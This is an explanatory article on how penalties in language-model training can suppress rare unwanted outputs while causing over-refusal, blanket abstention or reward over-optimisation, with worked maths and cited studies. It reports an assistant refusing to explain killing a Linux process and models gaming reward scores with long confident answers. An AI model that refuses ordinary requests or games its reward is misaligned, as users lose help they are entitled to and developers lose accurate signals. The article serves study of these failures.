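# Penalising rare unwanted behaviour in AI models without suppressing useful behaviour

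## How a penalty changes a model's behaviour

Language models such as ChatGPT and Claude learn in two broad stages. During pretraining, a model learns to continue text from a very large collection of human writing. During post-training, developers train it to behave like a useful assistant, and much of this work consists of rewarding some outputs and penalising others. Some penalties are for behaviour that appears in only a small share of outputs, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or inventing a court case. Developers also reward restraints, such as refusing a request, abstaining (answering "I don't know") or admitting a mistake. Each restraint is appropriate only in a limited set of situations, called its target context, and a model that shows it everywhere is of little use.

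Keeping the effect inside the target context has proved difficult. Several prominent chat models released in 2023 refused harmless requests because a single word in them sounded dangerous. Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on training models from human feedback, reprints a well-known case. A user asked how to kill a Linux process (that is, stop a program), and the assistant declined to help harm "Linux processes or any other living being". Lambert attributes such refusals partly to the training method, but also to the developers' guidelines for choosing training data, which set a balance between safety and other abilities, and to the instructions a company gives its model at deployment. Such refusals have since become less common.

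Over-suppression means reducing a behaviour, or useful behaviour that resembles it, outside the target context. For example, a child scolded for shouting in the house may also stop calling for the ball on the football pitch. The form that users of chat models know best is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. In the extreme case, blanket suppression, the model refuses, abstains or avoids an action in nearly every context. Rewarding a restraint can also lead to spamming, which means performing the rewarded action far more often than is useful. For example, a factory that pays its staff for each hazard they report may receive many reports of trivial ones.

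### Learning from sampled outputs

Researchers call a model a policy when they treat it as a rule that assigns each possible output a probability in each context. For a trivia question, a policy might assign a probability of 0.3 to the right answer, 0.6 to all wrong answers combined and 0.1 to "I don't know". A reward is a number that scores an output. It can come from a program that checks the answer or from a second model trained to predict human ratings.

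In reinforcement learning, the training software samples outputs from the model being trained (the policy), scores them, and compares each score with a baseline, typically the average score. An output's advantage is its score minus the baseline. The software then changes the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that outputs above the baseline become more likely and outputs below it become less likely. Policy gradient methods, the usual approach, calculate which small change in the parameters would raise each sampled output's probability fastest. They move the parameters in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, by an amount proportional to the size of the advantage.

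Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used version, takes its baseline from other answers to the same prompt. The software samples a group of answers and computes for each one

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4.5 and "I don't know" earns 0. The model produces four responses to a question: one right answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The rewards are 1, 0, −4.5 and −4.5, with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of about 2.52. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the right answer an advantage of +1.19, the abstention +0.79 and each wrong answer −0.99.

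So the abstention becomes more likely even though it earned a reward of zero, because the wrong answers pulled the average below zero. In this kind of training, the effect of a reward depends on the other rewards in the group. If all four answers had earned the same reward, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group, whether the answers were all excellent or all terrible. A penalty, however large, also can't directly correct an output that never appears among the samples.

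### The KL anchor

A policy that chases reward freely can drift a long way from the fluent, broadly capable model that pretraining produced. To limit the drift, developers often add a charge for moving away from the starting version. The charge uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Write p(y) for the trained policy's probability of output y and p₀(y) for the starting model's. Then

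KL = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / p₀(y) )

and training maximises the average reward minus β · KL, where the coefficient β sets the anchor's strength. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so in practice, as Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, explains, the software samples outputs from the trained policy, looks up their log-probabilities under both models, and averages the difference.

If training shifts a model from answering 90% of the time and abstaining 10% of the time to doing each half the time, the divergence is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or 0.51, ignoring the wording of its answers. With β at 0.05, the value in one public training codebase that Lambert cites, the divergence penalty is about 0.026 points. If the model always abstained, the divergence would be ln(1/0.1), or 2.30, and the divergence penalty would be 0.115 points. Even that is small compared with a 4.5-point penalty for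 a wrong answer.

The formula also determines the best policy under the anchor. This policy multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Lambert calls the result the reward-tilted reference. A larger β changes the starting probabilities less. At β = 1, an output that scores one point below an alternative keeps about 37% of its former odds against that alternative. At β = 0.05, it keeps about one part in 485 million. Two outputs with equal rewards keep exactly their old proportions. If a penalty hit one unwanted output and everything else scored the same, the ideal anchored policy would therefore lose that output and otherwise stay as it was.

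Developers disagree about whether a KL penalty is worth using. Early work on training language models from human feedback set a target for the divergence and adjusted β automatically to hit it. Later recipes mostly used a small fixed β, and many recent ones have no KL penalty. Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two large Chinese models, among the models trained without one. While building TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer's command line, Lambert's own group found that a small KL term made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out of the final version. Even without the penalty, training on a model's own samples favours solutions close to where it began.

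### When answering is worth the risk

The scoring in the GRPO example belongs to a family of rules that pay 1 for a right answer, charge L for a wrong one and give 0 for abstaining. For any such rule there is a break-even threshold, the probability of being right at which answering and abstaining earn the same on average. If the model is right with probability p, answering earns

p · 1 − (1 − p) · L = (1 + L)p − L

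on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is therefore the better choice exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L). With L = 1 the threshold is 1/2, or 0.50. With L = 4.5 it is 4.5/5.5, or 0.82.

| Fine for a wrong answer (L) | Break-even threshold | Average score for answering when 70% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | +0.70 |
| 1 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.20 |
| 4.5 | 0.82 | −0.65 |
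| 9 | 0.90 | −2.00 |

The idea is much older than language models. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, worked out the best rule for when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify an input, and described the tradeoff between its error rate and rejection rate. The 2023 paper *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits Chow with the cost-based formulation of the problem, and researchers now often call the break-even point Chow's threshold.

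Exam boards have used the same arithmetic. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point to India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and to earlier versions of the American SAT, which took marks off for wrong answers and told candidates so. Most tests of language models work like the top row of the table. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and under that kind of marking a guess can never score worse than an abstention. They propose turning the calculation round: choose the confidence t that an answer should have, set the fine at t/(1 − t), and state both in the question. A threshold of 0.5 then means a fine of 1, and a threshold of 0.9 means a fine of 9. (For 0.75 they print a fine of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

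Besides being fairer, stating the threshold lets a single model do best under every rule, because it can be cautious under one and bold under another. If the penalty is hidden, the model has to settle on one level of caution, which will be wrong for some users. Kalai and colleagues admit that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, which varies with the question and the person asking, and that no one can work this out for every case. Any particular value of the penalty, L, is therefore a rough judgement. Choosing 4.5 means deciding that one wrong answer does as much harm as four and a half right answers do good.

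### Two kinds of rarity

People often confuse two situations when they discuss penalties on rare behaviour. In the first, the model rarely produces an unwanted output. It might insult its user once in ten thousand conversations, and the developer would like it never to do so. The second involves a restraint that is rarely appropriate. Perhaps one request in five hundred calls for a refusal, and the developer wants the model to refuse those requests and no others.

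Counting the insults is mostly enough to measure them. For refusals, a developer needs to measure both how often the model refuses when it should and how often it refuses when it should not. A model that refuses every request gets a perfect score on the first measure, and an evaluation made up entirely of dangerous requests would not reveal that it also refuses requests it should answer.

In training, though, the two are connected, because a policy's probabilities must add up to one, so any probability a penalty takes from the unwanted output moves to other outputs. If all the other outputs scored equally, it would spread across them in proportion, as in the ideal anchored policy, with little noticeable effect, but they rarely do. In the group of four answers above, the right answer gained most and the abstention came next. On a harder question, the model might sample three wrong answers,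 each with a reward of −4.5, and one abstention with a reward of 0. Each wrong answer then gets an advantage of −0.58 and the abstention gets +1.73. Because the abstention is the only other answer in the group, it gains all the probability that the wrong answers lose.

This is the desired result on that question, but the same parameters also produce the model's behaviour on easy questions, so a push towards "I don't know" on one prompt can raise its probability on others. In *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) isolate the role of this sharing. They prove that for an imaginary policy with a separate adjustable number for every prompt, the penalty leads to the right decision on each prompt, provided the KL anchor is weak enough. Real models share nearly all their parameters between prompts, which is also why they can handle questions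 they have never seen.

Penalising a rare fault usually strengthens a restraint that is appropriate in only a few situations, unless the model has a good alternative similar to the faulty output. A model penalised for insults can give the same reply politely, and if the polite reply scores well, it will gain most of the probability that the insulting one loses. But a model penalised for inventing a fact has no such substitute when it does not know the true one. The penalty also has to apply to the right outputs, which is hard when the fault is rare because many of the outputs that even a good detector flags will be harmless.

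### Why a model might fall silent

A model penalised for wrong answers may end up abstaining on nearly every question. This can happen for at least three reasons, which require different remedies.

Abstaining from every question may be the best policy under the scoring rule. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses nine, and abstaining scores zero. Answering then raises the model's expected score only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. A model that is 85% likely to be right on every question loses half a point on average whenever it answers, so it does best by always abstaining. A developer who wants it to answer should lower the penalty or improve the model's knowledge.

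Training may also fail to produce selective answering even when the scoring rule favours it. Suppose a model faces ten questions, gaining 1 point for each right answer and losing 4.5 for each wrong one. It is 95% likely to be right on four of them and 20% likely on the other six. Answering all ten earns an average of −1.75 points per question, and answering none earns 0. The best policy is to answer only the four easy ones, which earns an average of 0.29 across all ten. But if the model cannot yet tell the two groups apart, training discourages it from answering either, and its coverage, the share of questions it answers, starts to fall on both. Che and colleagues show that under certain conditions coverage keeps falling until the model answers almost no questions, even ones it can still get right.

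The training method can also change how confident a model must be before it learns to answer rather than abstain. Suppose a GRPO group of four contains three abstentions and one real attempt. The attempt's advantage is +1.73 if it is right and −1.73 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the penalty. The two advantages are equal in size, so the break-even threshold moves to 0.50 whatever penalty the developer chose. Che and colleagues find that this happens once answers have become scarcer than about one per group. With a penalty of 4.5, training then encourages answers to questions on which the model has a 50 to 82% chance of being right, although the stated rule gives answering those questions a lower expected score than abstaining. Raising the penalty in response to the resulting errors would change nothing in such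 groups.

Lastly, training may find the best policy under the rule, but the rule may leave out something the developer cares about. Lambert calls this over-optimisation, in which the training reward keeps climbing while the quality people want levels off and then declines. It differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the reward on both new and old prompts, but the reward only approximates the goal. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target". Lambert's examples include long, confident answers that score well without helping anyone, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise a reward model's score.

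Che and colleagues distinguish their result from Goodhart's law. In their setting, the score matches exactly what the developer wants at deployment, and training still goes wrong. A developer who blamed Goodhart's law would rewrite a scoring rule that was already correct. It is just as easy to blame training when the rule is at fault. For example, if a safety rule takes off a point for every dangerous answer but nothing for an unhelpful refusal, a model that refuses every request gets the top score, and more training or a better algorithm would only produce that model sooner.

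## Screening for rare conditions and training on lopsided data

A developer has to find bad responses before penalising them. Nobody can read every output of a large model, so an automatic detector usually does the checking. Its hit rate is the share of bad responses it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless ones it flags by mistake. Doctors face the same problem of relying on an imperfect test when they screen healthy people for disease.

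Suppose a model writes one million responses and 100 of them are bad, a base rate of one in 10,000. A detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 90 of the bad responses and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9%, would be correct. If every flag brings a penalty, more than 99% of the penalties would fall on harmless responses.

Odds give the same result. Before the check, the odds that a response is bad are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies those odds by the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 90 here, so they become 1 to 111. A perfect hit rate would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.9% to 1.0%. With the original hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless responses for half the flags to be correct.

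A second check can help a great deal. If another detector with the same two rates examines the 10,089 flagged responses, about 81 bad ones and 100 harmless ones remain flagged, so 45% of the final flags are correct. This assumes the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. If both flag the same harmless responses, the second check removes none of them.

### Rare conversations on ChatGPT

Base rates this low occur in practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figure is 0.03% for heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent. Among people who use ChatGPT in a given week, the estimates are 0.07% for psychosis or mania, 0.15% for emotional attachment and 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

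The example above uses the lowest of these rates, 0.01% of messages. OpenAI makes the same comparison with a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and accepts some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases.

Even counting such messages is difficult. The detector in the example would flag 1.0089% of all messages, about a hundred times the true share. An analyst can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged share, then dividing by the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, which gives 0.01%. But an analyst who thought the false-alarm rate was 0.99% instead of 1% would get 0.021%, more than double the true share. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

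The company therefore also tests its models on sets of more than 1,000 conversations chosen to be difficult. On the set covering psychosis, mania and similar emergencies, the updated GPT-5 gave the desired response 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the previous version. Such a set can't measure how often the model treats an ordinary conversation as an emergency. The labels are also uncertain, because clinicians who rated the same responses agreed only 71–77% of the time.

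### More hits without more false alarms

Any detector can catch more cases if its operator lowers the threshold for raising an alarm, but false alarms then rise as well. A better detector can catch more cases without raising more false alarms. A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening is a good example. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in the *Lancet* paper *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

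Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of screening, and later excluded 19 from the analysis. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system sorted the examinations into those that needed one radiologist and those that needed two, and highlighted suspicious areas. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of the same women, provides the counts of cancers and recalls below. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls gives the number of false alarms.

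| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Hit rate (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI-supported group, with only seven more false alarms. The false-alarm rate was about 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI-supported group.

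The benefit to patients is less certain. Interval cancers are those that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. Their rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This met the trial's main aim of ruling out a rate more than 20% higher. The rates work out to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, so screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but doctors diagnosed only about 11 fewer afterwards.

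Some of the remainder may be dangerous cancers that AI helped to find years early. Others may be cancers that would never have caused harm. Detecting these would be overdiagnosis, in effect a false alarm, but they count as successes in the hit rate. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, that the trial measured neither overdiagnosis nor deaths.

Results from routine practice elsewhere point the same way, though they are weaker evidence than a randomised trial. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, cancer detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%.

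Breast cancer is also fairly common compared with the ChatGPT figures. About seven women in every 1,000 in the Swedish trial were diagnosed with it, and about 30% of the women recalled in the AI-supported group had cancer. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, only about one recall in 190 would be correct for a condition that affects one person in 10,000. A recalled woman also has further tests before anyone treats her, whereas a flagged response in training may be penalised immediately.

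### Costs and thresholds

Whether to act on a flag that is right 0.9% of the time depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Cost-sensitive learning is the branch of machine learning that takes this into account. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the basic rule, which is to estimate the probability of each possibility and choose the action with the lowest expected cost. A bank can reasonably refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate, because a fraud would cost it far more than an annoyed customer.

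If correct decisions cost nothing, raising the alarm is worthwhile when the probability of the rare condition is at least

false-alarm cost / (false-alarm cost + miss cost)

as Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, write it. This is the same kind of calculation as Chow's threshold. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1%, and the flags in the screening example fall just short. If it costs 200 times as much, the threshold is about 0.5% and the developer should act on all of them.

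Ling and Sheng point out that base rates and the penalties for mistakes are interchangeable, so doubling the share of rare cases has the same effect on the decision as doubling the penalty for a miss. If 1% of cases are positive and all mistakes carry the same penalty, a program that labels everything negative is right 99% of the time and is hard to beat. Many researchers regard this result as a failure, but Ling and Sheng defend it. The fault is in the scoring rule, as it is when a safety rule has no penalty for unhelpful refusals.

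Developers can account for one kind of error being worse than another by changing the mix of training examples. If missing a rare case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, they would keep all the rare examples and one in 99 of the common ones. Elkan instead recommends training on the original data and applying the threshold to the trained system's probabilities, because rebalancing had little effect on the learning methods he examined. Developers who change their minds about how bad each error is then only have to move the threshold, but this method needs reliable probabilities.

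### Rewards weighted by class

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, Lin, Chen and Qi (2019) make the rewards and penalties larger for rare examples than for common ones. Their network classifies one example at a time. On a rare example, it receives a reward of 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. On a common example, it receives λ or −λ, where λ is less than 1. Misclassifying a rare example also ends the round, so the network can receive no further reward in that round.

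They set λ to the number of rare examples divided by the number of common ones. With two rare examples for every 100 common ones, λ is 0.02, so 50 common examples together carry as much weight as one rare example. If we ignore the early end of the round, the network does best to call an example rare when the probability that it is rare exceeds λ/(1 + λ). Here that threshold is just under 2%, exactly the rare class's share of the data, so the network should call an example rare whenever it is more likely than average to be rare.

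One test used film reviews, with positive reviews made scarce in the training data. The score was the square root of the share of positive reviews classified correctly times the same share for negative reviews, so a network that got every review in either class wrong would score zero. With equal numbers of each, an ordinary network and the reward-trained one both scored 0.864. With two positive reviews for every 100 negative ones, the ordinary network fell to 0.034, which means it recognised only about one positive review in 900 if it got nearly all the negative ones right. At the same ratio, conventional cost-sensitive training scored 0.559 and the weighted rewards scored 0.682.

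The margins were narrower on images. Across all the datasets and ratios, the weighted rewards scored best in 22 of 23 comparisons. In the remaining one, adjusting the threshold after ordinary training, much as Elkan recommends, scored 0.901 against 0.890 for the weighted rewards.

Lin and colleagues then tried values of λ from one-twentieth to 20 times the class ratio. Performance was best when λ equalled the ratio and worsened in both directions. In the example with two rare cases per 100 common ones, a λ 20 times too large raises the threshold from 2% to 29%, so the network misses many rare cases. A λ 20 times too small lowers the threshold to 0.1%, so the network flags cases on very weak evidence.

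That optimum depends partly on the choice of score, which weights the two classes equally however rare one of them is. The film-review test set also contained equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so it couldn't show how many false alarms there would be at a realistic base rate. With one bad response in 10,000, the same method would flag any response with more than a 0.01% chance of being bad. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-class Imbalanced Training*, Yang, El-Bouri and colleagues (2022) used similar rewards to screen hospital patients for Covid-19 and got the best balanced scores on three of four test sets, but they still adjusted the threshold after training to reach a hit rate of about 90%.

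The threshold depends on the rewards for correct decisions as well as the penalties for errors. *SA-DRL* (2026) trains a detector for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files for money. The detector gains 1 point for a correct decision and loses 2 for a missed attack or 0.5 for a false alarm. Catching an attack instead of missing it therefore improves the reward by 3, and clearing a harmless program instead of flagging it improves the reward by 1.5. This two-to-one ratio puts the break-even threshold at 33%. Using only the penalties, which have a ratio of four to one, would wrongly put it at 20%.

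These rewards cut the rate of missed attacks by 43% and raised the false-alarm rate by 0.20 percentage points. Among a million programs of which 100 were ransomware, these changes would mean about 2,000 more false alarms and at most 43 more ransomware programs caught.

Standard GRPO can cancel out class weights. All the answers to one prompt share the same correct class, so the weight multiplies every reward in the group by the same factor, and dividing by the group's standard deviation removes it. The same division can cancel the size of a penalty.

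*AdsWorldEngine* (2026) addresses this problem when training a model to judge when a chatbot should show an advert. It deducts 2 points for an unwanted advert and 1 for a missed opportunity, and its version of GRPO preserves the size of that difference, which scaling would otherwise remove. Another option is to change the mix of prompts. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) draws a quota of prompts from each class, then selects those on which the model's answers differ. Without the quotas, the model overpredicted the common class and its performance collapsed on a set of hospital records.

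### When weights lose their effect

The effect of weighting can also fade in ordinary training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 17 different weightings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weighting strongly affected how many pictures the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had gone. Networks trained with different weightings agreed with each other about as often as networks trained with the same weighting from different random starting points.

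Weights matter when a model has to get some examples wrong, because they determine which mistakes add least to the training loss. A network large enough to classify every training example correctly does not have to make any of those mistakes. Theory for simpler networks predicts that the usual training method eventually places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, regardless of the weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of how the effect of the weights fades, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reproduced the fading on the same collection of images. Removing examples from one class, however, did change the predictions of Byrd and Lipton's networks.

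Weights can still be useful in a short training run, because their effect takes a long time to fade. BERT, an early language model, needed more than 100 passes through the data before its predictions settled under the most extreme weights, but developers typically fine-tuned it for three or four. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a network on 100 images each of two handwritten digits and ten each of two others. Ordinary training took 183 steps to start telling the two rare digits apart, while weighted training had improved on all four by step 70.

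Extra weight on the rare class also keeps its effect when developers retrain only a network's last layer, which has too few parameters to fit every example. In an idealised model of this case, Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that equalising the two classes' error rates requires a weight larger than the ratio of common to rare examples. If the rare class makes up 20% of the data and there are five examples per parameter, that ratio is 4 but the weight has to be 7. If the rare class makes up 1%, no weight can equalise the error rates unless there are more than 50 examples per parameter.

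### How large a penalty can be

A penalty in reinforcement learning changes the reward for an output rather than the weight of a training example. But its effect also depends heavily on whether the model can tell the contexts apart. The calculation below is this reference's own, and it describes the best policy under the reward, a policy that training may not reach.

Suppose that in some contexts the model can earn g points more by misbehaving than by holding back. In all other contexts, an honest and useful act earns u points more than holding back. The detector flags misbehaviour with probability d and the honest act with probability f, and it never flags holding back. Each flag deducts P points.

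Misbehaving earns g − dP on average, so it stops paying once P is greater than g/d. The honest act earns u − fP, so it remains worthwhile as long as P is less than u/f. A penalty that stops the misbehaviour and preserves the useful act must satisfy both conditions:

g/d < P < u/f

With d = 0.9, f = 0.01, g = 0.5 and u = 1, any penalty between 0.56 and 100 works. With a poor detector (d = 0.1 and f = 0.2), the penalty would have to be both greater than 5 and less than 5, so no penalty works.

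These conditions don't depend on the base rate, because each one concerns a single kind of context. The detector with the wide range is the one from the screening example, where over 99% of penalties fell on harmless responses. At P = 1, its penalties take an average of 0.01 points off a harmless response and 0.9 points off misbehaviour. A model that can tell the contexts apart will keep giving the harmless responses and stop misbehaving.

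Rarity returns when the model is unsure which context it is in. Let q be the probability that acting would be misbehaviour. Acting then earns q(g − dP) + (1 − q)(u − fP) on average. For penalties within the range, holding back is better when q exceeds

(u − fP) / ((u − fP) + (dP − g))

| Penalty P | Average reward for the honest act | Average reward for misbehaving | The model holds back when q exceeds |
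|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | +0.996 | +0.14 | never holds back |
| 1 | +0.99 | −0.40 | 71% |
| 10 | +0.90 | −8.50 | 9.6% |
| 50 | +0.50 | −44.50 | 1.1% |
| 120 | −0.20 | −107.50 | always holds back |

If the model can't distinguish the contexts, q is the base rate. At a base rate of one in 10,000, a penalty below about 99 stops none of the misbehaviour, and a larger one stops all of it along with every useful act. If half the contexts were bad, this threshold would be about 1.6. In either case, no penalty stops the harmful acts while keeping the useful ones. Most models will be somewhere between telling the contexts apart perfectly and not at all, and a larger penalty makes them hold back even when harm is less likely. At P = 50, the model gives up acts that are almost 99% likely to be harmless.

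An average false-alarm rate can also hide a much higher rate on one subject. Suppose the detector flags half of the responses on one harmless subject, such as suicide in literature, and no other harmless responses. If that subject makes up 2% of harmless responses, the average false-alarm rate is 1%, and the upper limit on P still appears to be 100. On that subject, however, f is 0.5 and the limit is 2. At P = 10, each response on the subject earns 1 point and loses 5 on average, so a model that can recognise the subject will learn to avoid it.

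## A fine for wrong answers that taught models to stay silent

When a model is penalised for wrong answers to factual questions, a program can check each answer against a known correct one. This avoids most of the problems with detectors, because nearly every penalty falls on an answer that is actually wrong. Training can still fail badly, and the clearest example came from a sensible proposal for marking tests.

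*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposed fining models for wrong answers and stating the fine in the question. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) developed their proposal further in a *Nature* article, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, where they call a question with visible scoring an "open rubric". They also point out that giving credit for abstaining has the same effect as a fine. Whether a model loses 3 points for an error or earns three-quarters of a point for "I don't know", answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right.

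In a test of this idea, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 4,326 factual questions with and without a simple precaution against invented facts. The precaution was to answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Under ordinary marking, it lowered every model's score (GPT-5 fell from 0.49 to 0.42), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a stated penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it raised every model's score (GPT-5 rose from 0.18 to 0.30).

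At fines of 3 and 9, however, all four models scored below zero without the precaution, even though the questions included the scoring rules. Answering "I don't know" to all 4,326 questions would have scored higher.

Kalai and colleagues meant the fine for tests, where it would influence which models developers choose to release. But a scoring rule can easily be used as a training reward, and several research groups have trained models with this one, which gives 1 point for a right answer, a fine of L for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Che and colleagues showed in August 2026 that this training can produce a model that abstains on almost every question, including ones it would get right.

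### Answering as a gate

Their analysis assumes that the model answers a question with probability p and otherwise says "I don't know". An answer is right with probability q. The average reward is m = (1 + L)q − L for an answer and zero for an abstention, so the average reward on the question is p · m.

Training doesn't set p directly. The network computes the log-odds of answering, v = ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero when p is 50% and rises as answering becomes more likely. A small change in v changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. The reward therefore pushes on v with a strength of

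reward push = p(1 − p) · m

The term p(1 − p) is the saturation factor. It peaks at 0.25, when the model answers half the time, and shrinks towards zero as p approaches either 0 or 1. At the lower end, training samples contain too few answers to learn from. If a model answers one time in a thousand, almost all its samples are abstentions, which carry no information about whether an answer would have been rewarded.

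Researchers already knew that learning slows down in this way. What Che and colleagues add concerns the KL anchor, which developers rely on to keep a model near its starting behaviour. For a choice between two actions, the anchor's pull on v is

anchor pull = −β · p(1 − p) · (v − v₀)

where v₀ is the starting log-odds. The last term grows as the model moves away from its starting point, much as a spring pulls harder when stretched. But the saturation factor multiplies this pull too, and it shrinks much faster than the distance grows.

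The ten questions from the first section were four easy ones (95% likely to be answered correctly) and six hard ones (20%). With a fine of 4.5, an answer earns an average of 0.725 points on an easy question and loses an average of 3.4 on a hard one, for an average loss of 1.75 per question across all ten. In this example, the model can't yet tell the two kinds apart, so the same gate applies to every question, and it starts out answering 90% of the time. With β at 0.05, the two forces are as follows.

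| Chance of answering | Saturation factor | Reward push | Anchor pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.09 | −0.158 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.438 | +0.027 |
| 10% | 0.09 | −0.158 | +0.020 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | −0.0173 | +0.0034 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | −0.0017 | +0.0005 |

The push towards silence is larger than the pull back towards answering in every row, so the gate keeps closing, but more and more slowly. The two would balance only when the model answered about one question in 180 trillion.

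The anchor is so weak here because the divergence barely rises as the model goes from near silence to complete silence. It is 2.22 when the model answers 1% of the time and 2.29 when it answers 0.1%, and it can't exceed 2.30. The KL formula averages over the trained model's own outputs, so answers the model has stopped giving hardly count. If developers swapped the two models in the formula and averaged over the starting model's outputs, the divergence would grow without limit as answers disappeared. Che and colleagues show that the swapped version would keep the model answering at a rate roughly proportional to β.

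Saturation also affects questions that the model almost always answers. If it answers a question 99.9% of the time, the factor is only 0.001, so the question contributes little to the update even if answering it brings a high reward. Early in training, most of the update comes from questions that the model sometimes answers and sometimes abstains on. If it usually gets those wrong, the shared gate starts to close on easy questions too.

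### A reward that rises as answers disappear

While a single gate controls all ten questions, the average reward is −1.75p, where p is the probability that the model answers. The reward is −1.58 when the model answers 90% of the time, −0.18 at 10% and −0.02 at 1%. A developer watching the reward would see it climb steadily and level off just below zero, as it might in a healthy run nearing its best result. They would have to track coverage separately to see that the model had nearly stopped answering. The model would be moving away from the best policy, which answers the four easy questions and earns +0.29.

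The saturation factor determines the shape of the curve. When p is small, and ignoring the anchor, p falls at a rate of about 1.75p², because the factor enters once in the push on v and once in the effect of v on p. Each halving of p therefore takes twice as long as the one before. Che and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the average loss shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/t, where t is training time.

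The silence can end if the model learns to tell easy questions from hard ones, because the few answers it still gives will then come increasingly from the easy ones. In the ten-question example, once the model is a little over seven times as likely to answer an easy question as a hard one, its remaining answers earn points on average and the push on the gate reverses. But it has to learn this distinction from the same rare answers, and the time needed grows exponentially with the gap in log-odds that it must open up.

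In one simulation, the average reward crossed zero after about 11,500 units of training time, but a deployed model that always chose its more likely option would have stayed silent until after 30,000. Under two other settings, such a model was still silent at 10 million.

### What the collapse depends on

In the simplified models that Che and colleagues analyse, the collapse happens only when three conditions hold together. Answering every question must lose points on average, the questions must share parameters, and the model must be able to abstain during training.

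If answering every question earns points on average, training pushes a shared gate towards answering overall. One set of simulations used a model that was 90% likely to be right on half the questions and 20% likely on the rest. With a fine of 1, answering everything earns 0.10 points per question, and training reached the best possible score. With a fine of 4.5, answering everything loses 1.48 points per question, and the trained model answered no questions. The best policy would have answered between 3.5% and 46.9% of them, depending on how well the model could tell the two halves apart.

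If each question had its own gate, saturation would slow training but not change the outcome. Training always pushes an easy question's gate upwards, however weakly, and losses from hard questions could not affect it. With β at 0.05, the log-odds would settle 14.5 above their starting value for an easy question and 68 below it for a hard one.

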